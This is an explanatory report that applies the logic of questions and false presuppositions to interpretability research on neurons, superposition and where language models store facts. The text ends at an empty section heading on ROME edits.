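# False presuppositions in questions about the insides of neural networks

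## What a question takes for granted

A question has a false presupposition when all of its answers imply something untrue. "When did you stop smoking?" has one if the person never smoked. No date is right, and the useful reply is "I never did". Philosophers and logicians study such cases in erotetic logic, the logic of questions and answers. Scientific questions can also have false presuppositions, and these can go unnoticed for years because the assumption is often part of the question's wording rather than a hypothesis that an experiment tests.

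Researchers in interpretability, the study of how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs, have asked which neuron represents a given concept, where a language model stores a given fact, what a model's features are (the properties of the input that it represents), which circuit (a subset of the model's parts) performs a task, whether a network encodes some property, and what a model believes. Each question takes for granted something about the network's organisation that is false or that nobody has established. The researchers who found this out seldom speak of presuppositions in the logician's sense, so reading their results as corrections of a question is mostly an interpretation added to their work. It requires some vocabulary from both logic and interpretability.

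An artificial neural network computes in stages called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. A neuron is one unit of a layer. For each input it outputs one number, its activation, typically by multiplying each incoming number by a weight, adding up the results and applying a simple function to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Training sets the weights. Researchers also study directions, which are weighted combinations of the activations in a layer, each treated as one quantity. If three neurons have activations 2, 0 and 1, the direction with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 1 has the value 2. Every neuron corresponds to a direction in which its own weight is 1 and the rest are 0, but most directions are not single neurons. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into short pieces called tokens and pass them through a stack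 of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately.

### Direct answers, presuppositions and corrections

The logician Nuel Belnap developed the standard account of presupposition in the 1960s. Van Fraassen (1980) summarizes it in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, starting with the kinds of answer a question can receive. His example is the question of whether you can get to Victoria both by ferry and by plane. "You can get there both by ferry and by plane" is a direct answer because it gives exactly the information asked for, and "yes" is shorthand for it. "You can get there by ferry" is a partial answer because it follows from the direct answer but says less. Someone who gives the direct answer and adds that the ferry ride is not to be missed gives a complete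 answer, which is one that implies a direct answer. A direct answer does not have to be true, so "You cannot get there by both" is also a direct answer, even if you can.

In 1958 the philosopher C. L. Hamblin proposed that the set of a question's direct answers is enough to identify it. Van Fraassen accepts this only tentatively, as a simplification, but it makes the next definitions easy to state. Let the direct answers to a question be A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ.

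- A presupposition of the question is any proposition that every one of these answers implies.
- The basic presupposition is the proposition that is true exactly when at least one direct answer is true. With a finite list it is simply "A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ".
- A correction is the denial of any presupposition.
- A relatively complete answer is a proposition that implies some direct answer once the basic presupposition is added to it.

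Van Fraassen's example is the question of whether someone wore the black hat or the white hat yesterday. The direct answers are "I wore the black hat" (B) and "I wore the white one" (W), and the basic presupposition is "B or W". If the person wore no hat, B and W are both false, and "neither" is a correction. The reply "I did not wear the white one" is not even a partial answer, because neither B nor W implies it. She might have worn both hats at different times. But a questioner who already believes "B or W" can conclude B from this reply, which makes it a relatively complete answer.

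Relatively complete answers can also mislead when the question's presupposition is false. Suppose someone asks a bareheaded person whether they are wearing the black hat or the white one. If the person says only "not the white one", the answer is true, but the questioner will believe they are wearing the black hat. Any experiment that works by elimination runs the same risk, because ruling out every candidate but one shows that the remaining candidate is correct only if one of the candidates had to be correct.

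A question can have a false presupposition without being confused. Van Fraassen reserves the word "foolish" for questions whose direct answers are all logically impossible, such as whether you wore a hat that is both black and not black or one that is both white and not white. Asking which hat someone wore is sensible, and its presupposition is false only when the person wore no hat. Questions about networks are similar. A network could have had one neuron for each concept, and researchers needed experiments to find out whether any did.

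According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, Belnap and Steel's 1976 book says that a question presupposes a statement if and only if the statement has to be true for the question to have a true answer. The encyclopedia's example is "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?", which presupposes that the country had exactly one President that year. This definition is equivalent to van Fraassen's, because every direct answer implies a proposition if and only if none of the answers can be true unless the proposition is true.

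Duží and Číhalová (2015), in *Questions, Answers, and Presuppositions*, object that defining a presupposition as whatever is "entailed by every possible answer" is imprecise, because the answer "no" can be ambiguous. "Did John manage to stop in time?" presupposes that John tried. "No" can mean that he tried and failed, in which case the negation has narrow scope and applies only to the managing. But the negation can also have wide scope and cover the whole sentence, so that "no" means "it is not true that John managed to stop". That is true even if John never tried, so not every possible answer entails that he tried, and the simple definition misses the presupposition. Duží and Číhalová therefore count only unambiguous direct answers, which for them excludes wide-scope negation, and define a presupposition as whatever each of the corresponding complete answers entails. Someone who knows that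 John never tried should say so instead of just answering "no".

They also distinguish presupposition from entailment. "The police found the murderer" entails that there was a murderer, but "the police did not find the murderer" does not, since the search may have failed because there was nobody to find. On their account, both sentences imply that the police were looking.

One of their examples shows why the distinction matters in practice. A software agent asks another whether all the trucks delivered their cargo. There are no trucks, but the second agent answers "yes" because, in textbook first-order logic, a statement about "all the trucks" is true when there are none. The first agent then tells the sellers that the goods have arrived. Answering "There are no trucks" would have prevented the error.

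The repair is needed mainly for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a network encodes a property, where a bare "no" can be ambiguous in this way. The older definition works well enough for questions that ask for a selection, because their ordinary direct answers are all affirmative. There is still disagreement about whether replies like "nobody" are direct answers or corrections. Duží and Číhalová hold that "Who is the Mayor of Ostrava?" does not presuppose a mayor, because "nobody" is a direct answer if the office is vacant, but that "When did the Mayor of Ostrava visit Brussels?" does presuppose one, at least when the mayor is its topic. The encyclopedia's treatment of the President example would make "nobody" a correction.

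The reply "none" to the question "Which neuron represents this concept?" could be called an answer or a correction of the question. It gives the same information either way. But someone who asks the question usually already believes that some neuron does, and "none" contradicts that belief, which is a good reason to call it a correction.

### Why-questions, and when a question arises

Van Fraassen holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the wording of a why-question does not settle what the asker wants to know. *The Scientific Image* (1980), the book the essay comes from, gives the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The asker may want to know why it was Adam who ate it, why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a fair answer to the last of these but a poor answer to the question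 about other fruit.

He accordingly identifies a why-question with three things, written ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the proposition that the questioner wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which fixes what sort of reason would count. "Why does the blood circulate?" can call for a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or for a function (it brings oxygen to the tissues), and these are different questions even if topic and contrast class are the same. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true exactly when P is true, every other member of X is false and A is true, where A must be a proposition that bears R to the topic and its contrast class. (The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon later objected that van Fraassen leaves R almost unrestricted.)

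Belnap's definition now gives the presuppositions of a why-question directly:

1. the topic is true;
2. nothing else in the contrast class is true;
3. at least one proposition of the relevant sort is true.

Van Fraassen calls the first two together the central presupposition.

In the general theory of questions, a question arises if and only if all its presuppositions are true. Van Fraassen uses a different test for why-questions, based on the body of theory and information that the people asking accept, which he calls K. A why-question arises in a context if K implies its central presupposition, that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and does not imply the denial of any of its presuppositions. The people asking therefore need not know that there is a reason to be found, as long as nothing they accept rules one out.

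The disease paresis shows the difference between a question that does not arise and one that arises but has no answer. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, and only a small share of them do. If Peter and Paul both have paresis, it makes no sense to ask why Peter has it rather than Paul. The question's central presupposition, that only Peter has paresis, is false, so the question does not arise for anyone who knows the facts, and the right reply is a correction.

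*The Scientific Image* describes a mother who asks why her eldest son, the mayor of his town, has paresis. She is comparing him with his brothers, and the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. Someone then asks the same question just after a conversation revealed that everyone at the mayor's country club has a history of untreated syphilis. The contrast class is now the club's members, and syphilis does not distinguish the mayor from them. The mayor has paresis and the other members do not, so the topic is true and the alternatives are false. The question still arises as long as medicine leaves room for some undiscovered factor, but nobody can give an answer, and there may be none.

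How the question lacks an answer depends on R. If R admits any event that led up to the illness, then "because he had syphilis" is a true direct answer, but a useless one, because it does not favour the mayor over the rest of the club. Van Fraassen allows that a question can have no telling answer even when all three presuppositions are true. If R admits only factors that set the mayor apart, and there are none, then the third presupposition is false.

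In another version of the example, chance alone decides which people with syphilis get paresis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the question of why one patient got it and another did not may then arise without having an answer, but also that the question should be rejected. On van Fraassen's definition, which verdict applies depends on what the person asking knows. Someone who does not know about the chance process can properly ask the question. Once the chance process is part of K, K implies that no distinguishing factor exists, so the question no longer arises. Van Fraassen compares this to a uranium atom that decays at one moment and not a little later. Physicists do not look for the reason because they take the theory to be complete on this point.

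A question can stop arising without anyone having answered it. The Aristotelians asked Galileo's followers why a body keeps its velocity when no force acts on it, but in the new mechanics this no longer needed explaining. James Clerk Maxwell accepted that electromagnetism needed a mechanical explanation, but as his theory succeeded, physicists stopped seeing the lack of one as a shortcoming. An abandoned question can also return. Chemists before Lavoisier explained the qualities of compounds, nineteenth-century chemists did not think these needed explaining, and later chemists took the question up again.

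A plainer case is Johannes Kepler's demand that a theory of the heavens explain why there are exactly six planets. Isaac Newton declined to explain this, which left the question open. The discovery of Uranus in 1781 removed the question by showing that there are more than six.

On this account, a question with a false presupposition still arises for people who have good reason to accept the presupposition, and they make no mistake in asking it. Van Fraassen defines "arises" this way only for why-questions, but the idea extends naturally to other questions. Whatever its form, a question does not arise for people who accept that one of its presuppositions is false, though it may be reasonable for others to ask it.

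### "Which" and "where"

Many of the questions that researchers ask about the insides of networks are simpler to analyze than why-questions. "Which neuron represents this concept?" is a which-question, a type that Belnap and Steel call elementary. So is "Where does the model store this fact?", since "where" means "at which place". Belnap's account applies to such questions directly, without the topic and relevance relation that a why-question needs. Two things determine the direct answers: a set of alternatives, which Belnap calls the subject of the question, and a request for a selection from that set, sometimes with a further claim about the selection, such as that it is complete.

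Context often supplies a question's alternatives. If someone holding a basket of apples asks which one you want, the candidates are the apples in the basket. If someone asks which neuron represents a concept, the candidates are the network's neurons, and the direct answers are "neuron 1 does", "neuron 2 does", and so on. The singular "which neuron" also normally carries a completeness claim, that no other neuron represents the concept. A direction that combines forty neurons is not among the candidates, so searching through them will not find it, however well it would serve the asker's purpose.

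### Four assumptions

The presuppositions of questions about networks fall into a few recurring kinds. The classification below is new to this report and does not come from Belnap or van Fraassen. It is useful only because it separates failures that call for different replies.

The *assumption of existence* is that the network has a state or part of the kind asked about. Similarly, asking a guest "Where did you park?" assumes that there is a parked car. If the guest came by bus, no street is a correct answer.

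The *assumption of uniqueness* is that exactly one item satisfies the question. For "What is your sister's name?", this assumption is false when the person has three sisters. Each of the three names is in a sense correct, but the question wrongly implies that one name is a complete answer. Whether a question carries this assumption can depend on how one reads it. Van Fraassen accepts the hat question even if the person wore both hats, whereas Duží and Číhalová read "Is Tom a student or a professor?" as presupposing that he is only one of the two.

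The *assumption about the unit* is that the item sought is the kind of thing named in the question, such as a neuron or a layer. A child who asks which piano key plays the chord of C major makes this assumption, but the chord takes three keys pressed together, each of which also belongs to other chords. This could also be classed as a failure of existence, since no single key plays the chord, but answering only that would suggest that the piano cannot play it. When the assumption about the unit fails, something in the network still performs the function, so a correction is incomplete until it identifies the right kind of thing.

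The *assumption of a single meaning* is that the question's key word, such as "stored" or "encodes", names one property. The answer to "Which is the biggest country in the world?" is Russia if "biggest" refers to area and India if it refers to population. Strictly, this is an assumption about the sentence, not a presupposition of a question. On van Fraassen's account, context has to settle which set of direct answers a sentence calls for, and until it does, there is no single question to have a presupposition. The sensible reply is to ask which sense the speaker has in mind. If neither party has noticed that there are two senses, each can give a true answer and think the other is wrong.

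Someone who asks which neuron represents the concept of a dog makes four assumptions: that something in the network represents it, that only one thing does, that this thing is a neuron, and that "represents" has a settled meaning. An experiment can refute any one of the first three without refuting the other two, but researchers have to settle what "represents" means before they can say what the experiment measured.

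## Which neuron represents this concept?

This question presupposes that exactly one neuron represents the concept, because each direct answer names one neuron and rules out the others. The presupposition is false if the network doesn't represent the concept at all, if several neurons each represent it on their own, or if several neurons represent it only jointly.

The idea that a concept might have its own neuron comes from neuroscience. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes two extremes among neuroscientists' theories of how a group of neurons carries information. In a local code, every stimulus has its own neuron. The usual example is the "grandmother neuron", which responds only to grandmothers. In a maximally dense distributed code, every neuron helps represent every stimulus.

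Sixteen items, four shapes in four colours, can be represented by codes ranging from local to distributed. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each item, such as a red triangle or a red square. Eight neurons are enough if four stand for the shapes and four for the colours. Four are enough if each is either on or off and every item has its own pattern, since there are 2⁴ = 16 patterns. People call both of the shorter codes "distributed", but "Which neuron represents red?" has a true answer only in the eight-neuron code. In the four-neuron code, each neuron is on for eight items and only four items are red, so no neuron represents red.

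Artificial neural networks seemed to contain concept neurons. Some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to curves, and researchers also reported interpretable neurons in image generators and text models. If every neuron represented a concept, one could explain a network by examining its neurons one at a time.

### Two questions that fail separately

Researchers usually gather evidence for concept neurons by picking a neuron, running many inputs through the network and looking at what the inputs that activate it most have in common. This addresses the question "What does this neuron represent?", which presupposes that the neuron represents exactly one feature. That presupposition is false for a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated features. "Which neuron represents X?" starts from a feature instead and presupposes that a single neuron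 represents it, which is false when the representation of X is distributed over several neurons.

AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles, describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In experiments on neurons like this one, only cats and cars activated them. If the neuron were responding to a shared property such as sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. So "What does this neuron represent?" has no single answer. But "Which neuron represents cats?" would still have a true answer if no other neuron responded to cats.

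To compare cases exactly, suppose that each feature adds a fixed pattern of activation to a layer, in proportion to how strongly the feature is present. That pattern is the feature's direction, and the same list of numbers can serve as weights for reading the feature back out. Say that a neuron represents a feature if the feature's direction is not zero on that neuron. With two neurons, all four combinations are possible:

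| Directions of the features | What does neuron 1 represent? | Which neuron represents feature 1? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | Feature 1 | Neuron 1 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | Two features | Neuron 1 |
| (1, 1) | Feature 1 | Both neurons |
| (1, 1), (1, −1) | Two features | Both neurons |

In the second row every neuron is polysemantic, yet each feature has one neuron and no other. The third row is the reverse. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network that behaves like it, with six neurons that computed the absolute values of three inputs. For each input, one neuron responded to positive values and another to negative values. Every neuron therefore dealt with one input, but no input had only one neuron. (One could count "positive" and "negative" as separate features, and then each would have its own neuron. The answer depends on what counts as a feature.)

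*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a network with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature, so some neurons must be polysemantic. This does not imply that any feature is distributed. In the second row, four features fit into two neurons, and every question of the form "Which neuron represents X?" still has a true answer.

### Three features in two neurons

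Superposition is the representation of more features than there are neurons, in directions that overlap. The following example has three features and two neurons:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−1/2, √3/2)
- feature 3: (−1/2, −√3/2)

These directions point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the strengths of the features, with zero for a feature that is absent. The activations are then

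neuron 1 = x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2

neuron 2 = (√3/2)(x₂ − x₃)

Only neuron 1 represents feature 1, so "Which neuron represents feature 1?" has a true direct answer. "What does neuron 1 represent?" has no such answer, because neuron 1's activation rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3. Features 2 and 3 are each represented by both neurons. Neuron 1's activation falls by the same amount for either feature, so only neuron 2's activation distinguishes them.

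The network can still recover the features. It can read one out by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and replacing a negative result with zero. If only feature 1 is on, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). The dot products are 1 for feature 1 and −1/2 for each of the others, so setting the negatives to zero gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. The same method works when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is on, because any two of the directions have a dot product of −1/2.

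The method goes wrong when two features are on together. With features 1 and 2 both at strength 1, the activations are (1/2, √3/2) and the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The read-out correctly leaves out feature 3 but gives features 1 and 2 only half their true strength. If feature 2 is half as strong as feature 1, its reading drops to zero. If all three features are on equally, both activations are zero, the same as when no features are on.

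This kind of error is called interference, and it happens when two or more features are on at once. If each of three features is independently on in 1% of inputs, interference occurs in about 0.03% of inputs, but if each is on in 50%, it occurs in 50%. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely on.

The triangle's orientation in the example is also arbitrary. Rotating all three directions by 15 degrees leaves every dot product between them unchanged, so the read-out works exactly as before, but no feature lies on a single neuron anymore. The true answer to "Which neuron represents feature 1?" therefore depended on an orientation that doesn't affect what the read-out recovers.

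Elhage and colleagues discuss this problem for real networks. A transformer's blocks add their results to a running total called the residual stream. If you rotate its coordinates and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, the model behaves identically, so there is no reason to treat those coordinates as natural units. A layer that applies a function to each activation separately, such as setting negative values to zero, is different because a rotation would change what it computes. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for its coordinates. On whether a neuron is interpretable, they call a privileged basis "a minimal condition for the question to even make sense". This is close to saying that the question presupposes a privileged basis, although they do not refer to the logic of questions.

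### How the evidence developed

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was an early challenge to neuron-by-neuron inspection. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that the practice relies on an "implicit assumption" that individual units are especially useful for extracting meaning. A logician would call this a presupposition, though they do not use the term.

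Szegedy and colleagues tested whether individual units are more meaningful than other directions in a layer. They chose random directions and collected the images that scored highest along each, both for a network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. The images for a random direction resembled one another as much as the images for a single unit did. In the digit network, the top images for one unit were digits with a diagonal straight stroke, and those for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the layer's whole space of activations and not in its individual units.

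The evidence came from looking at rows of images and judging them similar. A random direction also produces a neat set of top images, so such a set is no reason to think a unit special. Units could still match particular concepts better than random directions do, in ways that this kind of inspection misses.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a more exact test. The researchers used images in which people had labelled the regions showing each concept, and scored each unit by how well the region where it was active overlapped the labelled region. They then applied random rotations to AlexNet's representation, which mix a layer's units but preserve all its information. If units were no better than other directions, the scores should have stayed about the same, but they fell significantly. For most concepts, the best single unit also matched better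 than the best linear combination from the rotated version. In image classifiers, then, the assumption that a single unit represents a concept has some support.

In a language model, the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest different concepts depending on which collection of text they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one collection would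 have confidently concluded that the neuron represented just one of these concepts.

They then had people judge sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's top ten, a random direction's top ten or a random sample. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, 27 of the 33 from random directions and 4 of the 29 random samples. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

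Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and neighbouring sentences within a region are alike, so the sentences farthest out in almost any direction tend to share something. That would also explain what Szegedy and colleagues saw. But for 1.9% of pairings of a neuron with a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four collections, far more often than chance would produce.

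The study is limited as evidence about neurons because its "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final output, not units of an MLP layer. There is less reason to think these coordinates form a privileged basis, and so less reason to expect concepts to line up with them.

Neither study explained why a network would mix features. Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation and demonstrated it in small networks. They generated artificial inputs as lists of feature values, most of them zero, and trained a network to compress each list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. The read-out was the one in the triangle example plus a learned constant, and training determined the directions. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often each feature was zero. When the features were never zero, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the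 other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the zeroing step never stored more features than it had dimensions.

The reason is visible in the quantity that training minimizes. Write Wᵢ for the direction of feature i and Iᵢ for its importance. For the version without zeroing, the quantity is roughly

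Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum is the error from leaving features out, and it is zero when every direction has length 1. The second is the error from interference, which grows with the size of the overlap between directions, whether positive or negative. Zeroing negative readings changes the second sum, because when only one feature is on, a negative overlap produces a negative reading, which becomes zero and adds no error. All the overlaps in the triangle are negative, so it recovers single features perfectly.

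These networks had no privileged basis, so a further experiment applied the zeroing step to the middle layer as well and trained five neurons on ten features. When features were common, each feature the network represented had its own neuron. As features became rarer, the same network contained both single-meaning and polysemantic neurons. At the sparsest settings, both questions have false presuppositions, because each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, just enough for the ten features.

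A larger network computed absolute values for 100 features with 40 neurons. Many of its neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to one or more others. The highest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from the strong feature, so someone using the usual method of inspecting those activations would find a single meaning and miss the rest.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. They knew what the features in their small models were only because they had invented them. Their evidence about real networks is that the small models predict patterns already observed in them. For instance, real layers mix clean and polysemantic neurons, and in InceptionV1 polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where one would expect features to be more specific and so rarer.

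### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one of several explanations for it, so observing polysemanticity does not prove superposition.

A network can have enough neurons for all its features and still not give each feature its own neuron. In the last row of the table above, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) do not overlap, so a read-out can recover both features exactly even when both are on, yet each neuron responds to both. Elhage and colleagues note that a code like this can involve every neuron in every input without any superposition. Training can also leave neurons shared by accident. According to AISafety.info, the random weights at the start of training can make a constant fraction of neurons polysemantic, depending on the ratio of concepts to neurons.

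Some codes do not use directions in the simple way assumed so far. Small activations of a neuron might represent one feature and large ones another. Elhage and colleagues suspect that networks mostly avoid this because the next layer could not extract either feature with a single weighted sum. A network that memorizes its data might also use its neurons as the digits of a code, with a pattern for each item and nothing we would call a feature.

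A neuron may also seem polysemantic because the observer lacks the concept it represents. A neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would activate more strongly when the gas was heated and also when two different gases mixed. Someone who had never heard of entropy would think the neuron was responding to two unrelated things.

How to isolate features depends on why they don't match single neurons. If there are no more features than neurons, and the features' directions just don't line up with the neuron axes, a change of axes gives each feature its own coordinate. In superposition, no change of axes can do this because there are more features than axes.

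### "Which direction represents this concept?"

Researchers responded by asking which direction represents a concept. Every neuron is also a direction, so this question allows all the old answers as well as ones that involve several neurons. In the triangle, each of the three features has a direction. The question also makes sense for the residual stream and other representations without a privileged basis. Language models represent words as lists of numbers called embeddings. In a well-known result, taking the embedding of "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the embedding of "queen", as if gender had its own direction, though some researchers dispute this result.

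The new question also rests on assumptions. Elhage and colleagues state two of them, which they call decomposability and linearity. Decomposability means that a network's activations can be described in terms of features that can be understood separately, and linearity means that each feature corresponds to a direction. They argue for linearity by pointing out that networks consist largely of weighted sums, which makes a direction the easiest thing for the next layer to use. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* cites recent work in which some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, so linearity does not hold for every feature.

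Another assumption is that a direction means the same thing throughout activation space. Bolukbasi and colleagues found directions that were meaningful only in the region occupied by one collection of sentences. Random directions also misled their judges about as often as neurons did, so studying directions instead of neurons does not prevent the illusion of a consistent meaning. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

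More than one direction may also represent a feature, as in the triangle. Feature 1 adds the pattern (1, 0) to the layer, but (1, 0) is not always the best set of weights for reading it. The weights (1, 1/√3) give a reading of 1 when feature 1 is on alone and, unlike (1, 0), still give 1 when feature 2 is also on at any strength. However, an equally strong feature 3 now cancels feature 1 completely. Which direction represents feature 1 therefore depends on whether "represents" refers to what the feature adds or to what best detects it, and the best detector depends on which features tend to occur together. The two directions are the same when the features' directions do not overlap.

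Directions are also harder to search for than neurons. A researcher can go through a finite list of neurons, but has to find candidate directions first. One method is to subtract the activations for one word from those for another. Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of candidate directions.

### The case for neurons

The old question has true or nearly true answers in some networks. The curve detectors are one example, and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many other units that people can interpret, in networks that classify scenes and in networks that generate them. Reports like these mostly show that a unit responds to a concept. To show that neuron i is the only one that does, researchers also have to search for other units that respond to the concept, and listing interpretable units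 does not do this.

Another approach is to change the network so that the presupposition becomes true. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their small networks by penalizing the total activation of the middle layer, but the networks then did worse at their task. They expected the same trade-off in large models, because language models know about people whose names occur far less than once in a million words, and superposition works best for features that rare.

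In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers trained transformers with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then cut the trained model down to the parts it needed for each of several simple tasks. These parts often contained neurons that correspond to natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them. Sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable. According to a post with the same title, the aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, not a way to train the most advanced models. Success would show that a network can have concept neurons, but it wouldn't show that ordinary networks have them.

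*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes individual neurons in ordinary language models without assuming that each has one meaning. Most automatic methods write a single description for each neuron, which tends to be vague when the neuron is polysemantic. NeuronScope collects the texts that activate a neuron most, then uses language models to draft a broad description and split it into separate conditions. It groups similar conditions and revises each group's description according to how well it predicts the neuron's activation.

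The method found about 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, and about 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models. The revision step raised the correlation between predicted and actual activation by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. The main comparison is only with the same method without that step, so it provides little evidence about the benefit of splitting descriptions. The number of groups also depends on how the method divides and clusters conditions. Still, "What are the things this neuron responds to?" is a reasonable replacement for "What does this neuron represent?", and it has true answers for polysemantic neurons.

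In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the belief that neurons are a poor unit for explaining what a model does. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, then mixes them through a second set of weights to produce the output it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders had used this output. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, which have a privileged basis.

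Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They estimated how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributed to the choice, kept the top contributors and set the rest to their average activation. They needed about 100 times fewer components when they used activations instead of mixed outputs. With a better method of estimating contributions, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and setting those neurons to their averages nearly eliminated it. Getting similar results with sparse autoencoders takes about as many dictionary items.

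This result supports the assumption that neurons are a suitable unit, because here they work as well as the units designed to replace them. It does not support the assumption that a single neuron represents the concept, since the behaviour takes about 200 neurons. It also does not show that each of those neurons has only one meaning, because a neuron can contribute to verb agreement and to many unrelated things, and a test on verb agreement would not reveal the others.

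A second experiment comes closer to finding concept neurons. The model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out by hand 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. This selection makes the groups look tidier than the full set of 257, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete set still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

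One neuron in layer 23 had a strong effect by itself. Over 50 questions of this kind, multiplying its activation by factors between 0 and 2 could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of cases. This neuron is the study's best candidate for an answer to "Which neuron represents saying a capital?" But the same group contains three other neurons, all with "capital" in their descriptions, so it would still be false to say that only this neuron represents it.

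## Where is this fact stored?

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must have kept something from its training that links the two. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) opens with the question "Where does a large language model store its facts?" and answers that it stores them in the MLP layers of its middle blocks. Any direct answer names a place, and so implies that the model holds the fact as a separate item, that only one place holds it, and that this place is the kind of part the asker has in mind, such as a layer or a neuron. The question also presupposes that "stored" has a single meaning, which is doubtful.

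Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (being in the downtown of) and an object (Seattle). They ran experiments with causal tracing, which changes the model's activations as it runs but not its weights, and with ROME, which edits the weights.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The researchers record its internal state (a list of activations) at every layer and token position, along with the probability P that it gives to "Seattle".
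2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell what the subject is. The probability of "Seattle" falls to P*.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but overwrite the state h, at one layer and one token position, with its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual and gives "Seattle" the probability P*(h).

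The indirect effect of h is the probability that it recovers:

IE(h) = P*(h) − P*

The total effect of the noise is P − P*. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the clean probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 and the corrupted probability is 0.001, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring some state raised the corrupted probability to 0.462, that state would have an indirect effect of 0.461, half of the total.

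Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states in the final layers at the prompt's last token also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there. Restoring only the MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

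A further test checked whether the MLP layers helped produce the effect or just passed it on. It restored a state but kept the later MLP outputs at that token corrupted. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. So states in the lowest layers help only if the middle MLP layers can process them.

From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output properties the model has memorized about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well. If so, the architecture doesn't determine which layer stores a fact, though training might still have stored it in only one.

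Tracing is limited as evidence of where a fact is stored. Restoring a state might bring back "Seattle" because the weights at that layer supply the link, or because earlier weights supplied it and the state carries it forward. The researchers therefore turned to the weights.

### The ROME edit

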